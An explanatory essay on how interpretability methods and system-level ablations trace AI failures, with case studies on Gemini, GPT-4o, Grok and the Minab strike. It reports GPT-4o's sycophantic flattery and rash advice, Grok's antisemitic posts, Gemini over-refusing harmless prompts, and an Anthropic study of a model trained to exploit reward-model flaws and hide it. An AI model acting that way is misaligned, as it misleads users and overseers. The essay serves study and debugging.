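# Using interpretability to trace and correct failures in a health chatbot, an image generator and a satellite classifier

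## Three failures and the terms needed to explain them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, and not only by its inputs and outputs. Developers build a modern model by writing a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good enough. Nobody chooses what any single weight is for, so a developer can see that a model gave a bad answer and still have no idea why.

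*A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), an introduction for policymakers from the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), opens with three examples of AI failures. In the first, a healthcare chatbot built on a language model reassures a patient when it should have flagged a serious symptom. In the second, a video generator adds antisemitic or racist imagery to educational material for children. In the third, a satellite image classifier mistakes a military installation for benign infrastructure. ARI presents all three as hypothetical questions and asks whether anyone could trace what led to each output. It reports no actual incidents, so any evidence about such failures has to come from experiments on comparable systems.

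### How each model turns input into output

The chatbot works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Like most language models it is a transformer, a design that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described in the terms that interpretability researchers still use. The model starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's, so that "chest" can affect what the model computes at "pain". The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

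h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

where h_ℓ is a token's vector after layer ℓ. This running vector is the residual stream. It does no processing itself, and the layers communicate only through it. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all the later ones unless some layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this step in one line of algebra. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reassuring paragraph takes perhaps a hundred such rounds. No single round contains the whole decision to reassure, although an early phrase like "this is usually harmless" makes some continuations much more likely than others. This makes the decision hard to trace, because most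 methods for tracing a computation through a model still explain one token at a time (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

The video generator works differently. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) divides the usual design into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoiser, now often a transformer too, starts from random noise and refines it over many steps, guided by the text vectors. The clip stays in compressed form until a decoder expands it into frames of pixels. *Count Once, Carry Through* (2026) describes Wan, a video model in which one kind of attention relates patches of the clip to each other across space and time, and another, cross-attention, relates the patches to words in the prompt. Diffusion systems of this type usually process the whole sequence at once, though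 MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes one that predicts frame by frame. So an offensive image normally takes shape gradually rather than at a single moment, in all its frames together, as the denoiser removes the noise.

A satellite classifier is the simplest of the three systems. It passes an image's pixels through layers to produce one score for each class on a list that its developers fixed before training, and it picks the class with the highest score. Barez and colleagues recall work from 2014 on an early image classifier whose first layers detected edges and whose deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. In the military case, if the developers left radar stations off the list and included no "none of these" class, the classifier must label a radar station as a warehouse, a power plant or some other listed class. Examining the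 network's internals won't reveal this fault because it is in the list.

### Names for what is inside

An activation is one of the numbers a network computes at a layer while it processes a particular input (the word can also refer to all of those numbers together). Activations change from one patient to the next, unlike the network's weights. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical cases. The model has 28 layers, and the residual stream at each layer has 3,584 numbers per token. For a 100-token message, that makes about ten million numbers before the model starts its reply.

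To make sense of them, researchers look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "medical emergency" or "sarcasm". They look for directions because a single unit of the network, a neuron, often responds to several things that have nothing to do with each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a useful line between features and components. A component, such as an attention head, is a place where computation happens, and anyone with the code can point to it. A feature is a hypothesis about what the network computes with, and it can be wrong. (Much of the literature on input attribution also uses "feature" for a piece of the input, a pixel or a word, which causes endless confusion.)

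Researchers can check for a feature with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about that property in a form that a simple classifier can detect, but the model may not use that information.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the developers wanted the model to recognise. If nearly every military site in a set of satellite images lies in desert and nearly every civilian one near a town, a classifier could score very well by recognising sand, but it would get a base in the suburbs wrong. Test images from the same collection would not expose the problem. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models can have identical inputs and outputs while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts.

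ARI hopes that better understanding would let people "audit, debug, and control" AI systems. Auditing a model means judging whether it is fit for use, debugging it means finding and removing the cause of a failure, and controlling it means changing or limiting its behaviour in use. Only debugging requires knowing the cause. An auditor may reject the chatbot on its error rate alone, and an operator can control a video generator by filtering its output. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) assigns these tasks to different people: auditors and policymakers enforce compliance, engineers who deploy a model debug failures in their application, and developers remove or strengthen particular behaviours. Most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations, which the owners of proprietary models seldom give to outsiders.

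### Four questions in one

Somebody who asks why the chatbot reassured the patient could be asking any of four things:

1. Which part of the input mattered?
2. What did the model represent internally?
3. Which computation turned that into the output?
4. What in training put it there?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) cover three of these questions in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They distinguish attribution to the input, to the model's components and to the training data, and show that researchers use much the same techniques for all three, such as removing something and measuring what changes. The question about representation is different because a probe shows only what the activations contain, not how much anything contributed to an output.

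A hypothetical patient writes that a headache came on within seconds, the worst ever, after a stressful week at work. Attribution to the input might show that "stressful week" did most to push the reply towards reassurance. This could happen whether the model's activations represented the headache as an emergency and something later outweighed that, or never represented it as an emergency at all. A probe could help to distinguish these cases. If it showed that the emergency was clearly represented, the engineer would still have to find out which layers failed to use that information, or which others pushed the reply towards reassurance. Even a complete map of those layers would not show why they behave this way. The cause might be years of web text about ordinary headaches, or a later stage of training in which human raters preferred a calm tone.

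Basu and colleagues measured part of this. They gave Qwen 400 case descriptions, 144 of which physicians had judged to be hazards, and the model flagged 65 of the 144 (45%). Yet a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case about 98% of the time. This was an encouraging answer to the second question, but it did not lead to a reliable fix. When the researchers altered the activations to correct the 79 misses, their best attempt on Qwen corrected 19 of them and made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught before.

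I would not take the gap quite at face value, a reader might say, and there are grounds for that.

One percentage measures ranking and the other is a hit rate, so the 53-point gap the paper reports mixes two scales. The make-up of the cases matters more. One physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real patient messages. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from the physician's cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 83%. Some of the near-perfect score may therefore reflect writing style, which would be a shortcut in the probe itself.

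### What counts as a cause

Something inside a network causes an output if changing it, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that an event E depends causally on C when E would have occurred if C had, and would not have occurred if C had not. Researchers can test this directly in a network by running an input, then running it again with one internal value changed, and comparing the outputs. The difference is the indirect effect of that value.

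"The rest" means the input, the weights and any randomness, such as the noise from which a video generator starts. It does not include what the network computes after the change, because the change affects the output through those later steps. Neural networks are unusually good subjects for this kind of experiment because, unlike a patient, a network can be rerun with the rest held fixed.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a model that refuses a request. An internal representation of toxicity may have caused the refusal, or the cause may have been the mention of a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text. Both are correlated with refusals in the data, so observation alone may not show which one was responsible, but changing one while leaving the other alone can. This matters because a model that refuses based on toxicity is much more likely to behave well on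 new requests.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the conclusions from such an experiment extend. It uses a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung is association, such as a probe predicting refusals from the activations at some layer. This shows only that refusal can be read from those activations, since an earlier layer might be driving both the activations and the refusal. The middle rung is intervention. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested, but other routes to the same behaviour may exist, and results may differ on new prompts. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns what change would have altered the output for one particular prompt.

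ARI's three questions belong on that top rung because they concern individual cases, such as what drove one reply to one patient or what led a classifier astray on one image. An experiment showing that a component matters on average over many messages establishes only that it may have mattered in a particular case. Repeating the experiment on the input that failed gives more direct evidence, but Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim of necessity also requires an explicit account of what stays fixed, and they consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable for now. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

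### ARI's two families of methods

In 2025, ARI sorted the available methods into two families and was not fully satisfied with either. In mechanistic interpretability, which ARI summarises as "precise but impractical", researchers try to identify the specific components behind a behaviour and how they connect. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. ARI highlights a feature that Anthropic found in one of its models. The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to indirect descriptions of it, and when researchers boosted it, the model talked about the bridge whatever the prompt. ARI calls this an outlier. It considers a feature that researchers labelled "word starts with the letter S" more typical, because that feature frequently failed to respond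 to the word "short".

Representation interpretability studies a model at a coarser level. Researchers run the model on pairs of examples that differ mostly in one trait, such as a sarcastic remark and a sincere one, and take the difference in activations as a direction for that trait. They can then steer the model by strengthening or weakening the direction while it runs. ARI judged these methods practical but imprecise. The directions blend traits, so suppressing toxicity may also suppress justified confrontational language, and adding a direction for success at mathematics does very little to improve mathematical reasoning.

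The division is useful, but not all researchers draw the line there. Barez and colleagues call a method mechanistic if it works on a model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention, so a steering direction can qualify once somebody has tested it. The medical experiment modestly supports ARI's ranking. Boosting features from a sparse autoencoder corrected none of Qwen's 79 missed hazards, while a coarser steering direction corrected 19. But Basu and colleagues had trained their autoencoder on only those 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, far more than "a few". A better autoencoder might have corrected some of the missed hazards.

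## Finding which part of the system failed

A deployed AI system contains more than a neural network. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh list components that may sit between a language model and its user, including a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation), documents from a knowledge base, memories of earlier chats, and filters that block some inputs or outputs. A fault in any of these can look like a fault in the model.

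Their example is an imaginary mental health chatbot for a company's staff. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the combined text as a crisis. The language model then receives a crisis plan and writes a reply based on it, and the employee's passing remark about stress leads to a formal report. Searching the language model's activations for the error would be a waste of time, because it happened before the model received any input.

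An investigator should examine the whole system before looking inside the network. This doesn't require access to activations, but much of it requires the operator's logs, which outsiders seldom get.

### Reproducing the failure

The investigator first saves everything the failure depended on. For the chatbot, this includes the complete text that reached the model (the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents) and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. For the image generator, the settings include the seed, a number that fixes the noise from which the image starts. For the satellite classifier, the investigator needs the original image file with its date and coordinates, and a record of any cropping or resizing.

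The exact version matters too, and a product's name does not identify it. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within about a year. It released all of them under the same name.

The next step is to rerun the system on the same input. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so a bad reply might occur one time in three or one time in ten thousand, and these rates call for very different responses. If k of n reruns fail, the estimated failure rate is p = k/n, with a standard error of about √(p(1−p)/n). Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures the patient in 2% of runs. Ten reruns will show no failure about 82% of the time, and an engineer could easily stop investigating. Even 100 runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of nearly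 3%, because a system that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. A 3% failure rate would produce 30,000 bad replies over a million similar messages.

With a video generator, it makes sense to rerun with the original seed first, to confirm that the saved record is complete, and then with many other seeds, to measure how often the failure occurs. A satellite classifier usually gives the same scores for the same image every time, so the investigator has to vary the image instead, using photographs of the same site on other dates, slightly different crops, and photographs of comparable sites.

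### Changing one element at a time

Once the failure rate is known, the investigator changes one component, holds the others fixed and measures the rate again. Researchers test causation inside networks in the same way, but on smaller parts. The test works best in both directions. If the suspect is an instruction, the investigator removes it from the failing system to see whether the failures stop, then adds it to a working system to see whether they start. Deleting a sentence can change a model's behaviour for incidental reasons, so repeating the test with a harmless sentence of similar length is a useful control.

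The number of runs matters even more for comparisons. If a deletion cuts the failure rate from 20% to 10%, 20 runs of each version would show about 4 failures against 2, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100 runs of each, the expected gap of ten percentage points is about twice its standard error of five points, which is just about enough to distinguish it from chance. The questions must also be asked the same way each time, because changing the answer format alone can shift a chatbot's triage score.

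Changing one thing at a time can miss failures caused by two changes that are harmless separately. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with blended soup, where nobody can take out the ingredient that tastes off, and the fault may lie in a combination of ingredients. The remedy is to test combinations, but five changes that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 versions, or 3,200 runs at 100 runs each. That is practical when the changes are sentences in a prompt, but changes to training require training another model for every version.

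For ARI's three cases, these are the components to check first:

| Case | Possible faulty component | Quick test | Result that points inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot | System prompt, such as an instruction to be calming | Delete the instruction and rerun | The chatbot reassures just as often |
| Health chatbot | Retrieved documents or memory | Turn retrieval off, then supply a correct medical guideline | It reassures even with the correct guideline in its input |
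| Health chatbot | Output filter or user interface | Compare the model's raw reply with what the patient saw | The raw reply already lacks the warning |
| Video generator | Prompt rewriting | Read the rewritten prompt, then send the original straight to the generator | A harmless prompt still yields offensive imagery |
| Video generator | Output filter | Run the filter on the saved clip, then count offensive clips with the filter off | The generator keeps producing them across many seeds |
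| Satellite classifier | List of classes | Look for a class that fits the site | The right class exists but gets a low score |
| Satellite classifier | Training labels | Ask analysts to relabel similar training images | The labels are right and the error remains |
| Satellite classifier | Image archive or site database | Check the date and coordinates, then classify a current image | The classifier also gets the current image wrong |

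A broken filter explains why children saw the video generator's clip, but not why the generator made it. An operator who repairs only the filter has controlled the failure but still has to debug the generator.

Labels take the most work to check because a training set may hold millions of images. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a tool that narrows the search. It starts from a wrong prediction, estimates which training examples most influenced it, and traces those examples back through the data-preparation steps that produced them. An investigator could use it to find, for example, a script that had merged "radar station" into "communications mast". The influence estimates use the model's gradients (how its errors change as its weights change), so this method already uses some information from inside the network. Checking the labels of similar training images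 by hand is slower but requires only the data.

### Gemini and GPT-4o

Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people in February 2024, about three weeks after launching the feature, because some were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return only one ethnicity, but it had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

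If Raghavan's explanation is right, the inaccurate pictures came largely from a correction for an earlier bias, so looking for prejudice in the training data would have been the wrong way to start. Raghavan did not say how often the pictures went wrong or which component held the "tuning". The word could mean further training, which changes the weights, or a step that rewrites the user's prompt to add words about ethnicity. An engineer could quickly find out which by sending the original prompts directly to Imagen 2, the underlying image model.

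On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

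In a hypothetical example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the frank reply. If the main signal gets 70% of the weight and user ratings get 30%, the frank reply totals 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours flattery even though nobody chose it as a goal.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one might expect with a model that had learned to please them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

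OpenAI first changed the system prompt to limit the damage and then restored the previous version. The rollback gives good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it can't separate the effect of the new reward signal from the effects of the changes to memory and the fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and reported no experiment in which it retrained the model with one change left out. It had judged each change beneficial individually, so the combination may well have been the problem. Training on user ratings is risky for a health chatbot because a worried patient may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that says not to worry.

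### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. According to xAI, an update late on 7 July to code upstream of the chatbot added obsolete instructions to its input, where they stayed for 16 hours. Staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments", removing parts of the instructions to see what changed, and blamed three lines. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said the lines led Grok to go along with hateful threads when it should have refused.

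This is stronger evidence than Google or OpenAI offered, because xAI reported experiments on the suspect component. xAI also said that its other services built on Grok models were unaffected, which fits a fault outside the model. But it published no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether removing the lines ended the behaviour or only made it rarer. Engadget also noted that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references unprompted, which an instruction to match other people's tone doesn't easily explain.

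A different instruction, not among the three that xAI blamed, may have contributed. Czopek (2025), in PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed out that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The New York Times tested Grok under successive versions of its instructions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the updates up to 11 July had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. If only the instructions changed between tests, something else in the system, most likely the trained weights, determined which answers moved.

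The name "MechaHitler" then reappeared for a different reason. Later that month, xAI explained that a newer model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral meme about the earlier incident (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Here the fault was in the retrieved text. An engineer looking for the old instructions would have found nothing, but turning off web search would have revealed the cause immediately.

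### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*; other counts put the total as high as more than 170. The US military treated a civilian site as a military one, the reverse of ARI's satellite case.

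The building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had separated the school from the compound between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible from 2017. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes. But the analyst's software had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

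The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, but pictures from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. Unless the pictures were too poor to show these features, the likelier fault is that people relied on the site's old classification and did not look closely at the pictures.

The role of AI is harder to establish. US forces were choosing targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes as a program for combining data and supporting decisions. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a US report that some Central Command staff had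 expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency". Staff who expected software to catch stale records and officials who skipped the alerts could both have contributed to the failure. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people rather than AI.

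Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings. That day, O'Connor summed up the reported causes as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. No public evidence shows that a classifier misread an image of the school.

Nobody has published the most informative test, which would be to correct the database entry, leave everything else as it was on 28 February, and run Maven again. If the school dropped off the list, the database entry would be enough to explain the recommendation, and examining the inside of any network would add little. If Maven still recommended the school, there would be a cause to look for inside the software.

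### What these accounts leave unexplained

An engineer who finds the faulty component knows what to remove, but often not why it had so large an effect. The three lines that xAI blamed are fairly ordinary. Plenty of operators ask a chatbot to match a user's tone and sound human, and their chatbots don't praise Hitler. xAI said that the lines led Grok to ignore its "core values", but this describes the failure more than it explains it. The lines might have weakened whatever normally makes the model refuse, or brought out an extremist persona it learned from its training text. Deleting them works in either case, but an engineer who doesn't know which happened will struggle to predict what other wording would cause the same failure.

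The GPT-4o account leaves a similar question open. People rated individual replies, yet the model became more willing to flatter users, feed their anger and encourage rash decisions, all at the same time. Training may have strengthened one general tendency to please, in which case weakening a single direction in the activations might reduce all of these behaviours. Or it may have taught the model several separate habits that earned good ratings, in which case a repair that stopped the flattery could leave the rash advice in place. An engineer can't tell which happened from the reward signals or the rollback, and would have to look at the activations.

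## Methods for locating a cause inside the network

Most methods for looking inside a network measure how some change affects the output, so the investigator first has to express the failure as a number, the score s(x) for an input x. For a satellite classifier, a natural choice is the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the class it picked. For a chatbot, the investigator can fix the opening of the reply, such as "You should", and compare two continuations. A language model computes a raw value called a logit for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit for "seek" (the start of "seek emergency care") minus the logit for "wait" measures how strongly the model favours urgent advice at that point.

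An image generator has no pair of answers to compare. One substitute is to run a separate classifier on the finished picture and use its score for content such as antisemitic symbols, but that classifier's mistakes then affect the investigation.

### Attribution to the input

The cheapest test is occlusion. The investigator removes one part of the input and runs the model again:

occlusion_i = s(x) − s(x without part i)

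Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and measures how the model's score changes. The part might be a phrase in a patient's message or a small square of a satellite image, which the investigator paints grey. The method needs one extra run per part and no access to the weights, so an outsider can use it if the operator reveals the scores.

Occlusion fails when either of two parts is enough to produce the same effect. Suppose a message mentions both a stressful week and looming deadlines, and either phrase alone lowers the score from 2 to −1 (the numbers are invented). Removing one phrase leaves the score at −1 because the other is still there. Occlusion therefore gives each phrase a value of zero, although together they caused the whole drop.

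Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a part's effect over every combination of the other parts:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(S with i) − s(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S runs over all sets of parts that leave out part i, and s(S) is the score when the input contains only the parts in S. In the example, adding a phrase lowers the score by 3 when it comes first and by 0 when the other phrase is already present, so each phrase gets −1.5. The values always add up to the difference in score between the complete input and an empty one. An exact calculation requires scoring all 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for a message with 20 phrases, so investigators usually estimate the average from random samples. Many of the combinations are also fragments that no patient would write, and an investigator may learn little from them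 about how the model behaves on real messages.

Integrated gradients are faster but need the weights. The investigator picks a neutral baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves from it to the real input in small steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

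Each pixel's value is its distance from the baseline times the average gradient between the two. For text, the calculation uses the tokens' vectors instead of pixels. These values also add up to the total difference, s(x) − s(x′). In practice, a sum over a few steps approximates the integral. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ten steps to apply the method to a language model's internal activations, and they warn that it is noisy in deep models.

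The choice of baseline affects which pixels can get credit. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0 and gets no credit, however much it affects the score. If a classifier recognises radar dishes by their shadows, the method could miss this when the baseline is black.

### Reading the activations

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability that some property is present:

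p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over labelled examples, where y is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if it doesn't. This takes minutes on an ordinary computer once someone has collected the labels. An investigator can train a separate probe at every layer, and if "emergency" is easy to read at layer 12 but not at layer 20, the layers in between are the first place to look. But the investigator has to think of the property beforehand, so a probe for emergencies won't reveal that the model represented the patient as a hypochondriac.

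Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need a list of properties. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe, an encoder turns the activation h into a much longer vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to lower the loss. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes large entries in z, which drives most entries to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. A common newer design drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries of z.

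Each entry of z is an unlabeled candidate feature. Researchers, or more often another language model, label it by reading the texts where its value is high and guessing what they have in common. Peng and colleagues list labels from earlier work on language models, including "Meningitis symptoms", the kind of feature that someone debugging a health chatbot would hope to find.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the missing part may matter to the failure. Features can also split, so that one stays inactive on some inputs that fit its label. In ARI's example, a "starts with S" feature did not activate on "short", probably because of absorption, in which a narrower feature (here one for the word "short") activates in place of the broader one. An investigator who saw that a "medical emergency" feature was inactive could wrongly conclude that the model had missed the emergency.

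Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser V, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation:

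loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. A fraction of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The natural-language autoencoder did well in a difficult test. Anthropic had trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study of flaws in reward models, the models that score replies during training. One of these flaws was an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the variant to exploit most of the flaws and conceal this. AI agents using the natural-language autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not reliably help them. The choice of layer mattered, though, because a natural-language autoencoder trained on a layer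 two-thirds of the way through the network described some of the individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

The explanations contain many false claims. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims by Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were plausible 64% of the time when they were about a text's theme, but only 24% of the time when they were about a detail. The same article describes an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in which one autoencoder's training deliberately started from false descriptions. That autoencoder ended up explaining 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normally trained one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true. The normally trained autoencoder was also wrong most of the time, so the result may not fully carry over to larger models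 with better training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and checking them by other means. The amount of text also limits the method. It produces about 500 tokens of explanation for each activation, so a 100-token message from a patient would yield some 50,000 tokens to read.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests for a cause, and not only for an association. The investigator finds an input that the model handles correctly and that closely resembles the failed one, then copies part of the network's state from one run to the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it into three runs:

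1. Run the model on the clear case and save its activations.
2. Run it on the failed case and record the score.
3. Run it on the failed case again, but replace one activation with the saved one.

This example uses invented numbers. The failed case is the message about a sudden, terrible headache "after a stressful week at work". The clear case is the same message, but ending "after a quiet evening at home". The score is the logit for "seek emergency care" minus the logit for "wait", treating each as a single token. It is 3.0 on the clear case and −1.0 on the failed case. The investigator then reruns the failed case, replacing the residual stream after layer 18 at the last token before the model's answer with its value from the clear case, and the score rises to 2.0.

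share restored = (s_patched − s_failed) / (s_clear − s_failed) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 75%

So by layer 18, most of the effect of the changed words had reached the last token. The other 25% took some other route, perhaps through later attention heads that still read from "stressful week". Repeating the swap at every layer and token position narrows this down. If the share at the last token jumps from 10% to 70% between layers 14 and 15, something in layer 15 moved the information there, and the investigator can patch that layer's attention heads one at a time. For a 28-layer model and a 100-token message, a full sweep takes 2,800 runs, which is practical. If the model lets each token draw only on earlier ones, the investigator can skip the positions before "stressful", because their activations are identical for both messages.

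The 75% is the share of the score difference between the clear and failed cases that the patch restores, not the share of patients who would now get good advice. The shares for different layers don't add up to 100%, because a patch at a late layer includes the effects of earlier ones. The figure also depends on the measure. Considering only the two options, the invented scores correspond to probabilities of emergency advice of 95% in the clear case, 27% in the failed case and 88% after patching, so the same patch restores about 90% of the difference in probability. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences, partly because probabilities can hide components that make the right answer less likely.

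Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of making the contrasting input: adding random noise to the important words, as some earlier work had done, and swapping those words for similar ones, such as one landmark for another. When they looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalls facts, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and they advise swapping. This is a good reason to rewrite the patient's message carefully rather than add noise to it.

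The contrast also determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of asking which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Swapping the names reveals components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing in both runs. Likewise, the headache pair can show how the model handles stress, but the investigator needs another pair, in which the symptoms differ, to learn how it handles the headache.

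Patching an activation from the clear case into the failed one shows whether it is enough to restore the right behaviour, and patching in the other direction shows whether it is necessary for that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two results can differ. Suppose a model recommends an ambulance only if one attention head detects sudden onset and another detects severity. If neither head detects its sign in the failed case, repairing one alone changes nothing, but damaging either one in the clear case stops the recommendation. If instead either head is enough by itself, repairing one fixes the failed case, but damaging one in the clear case changes nothing because the other still triggers the recommendation.

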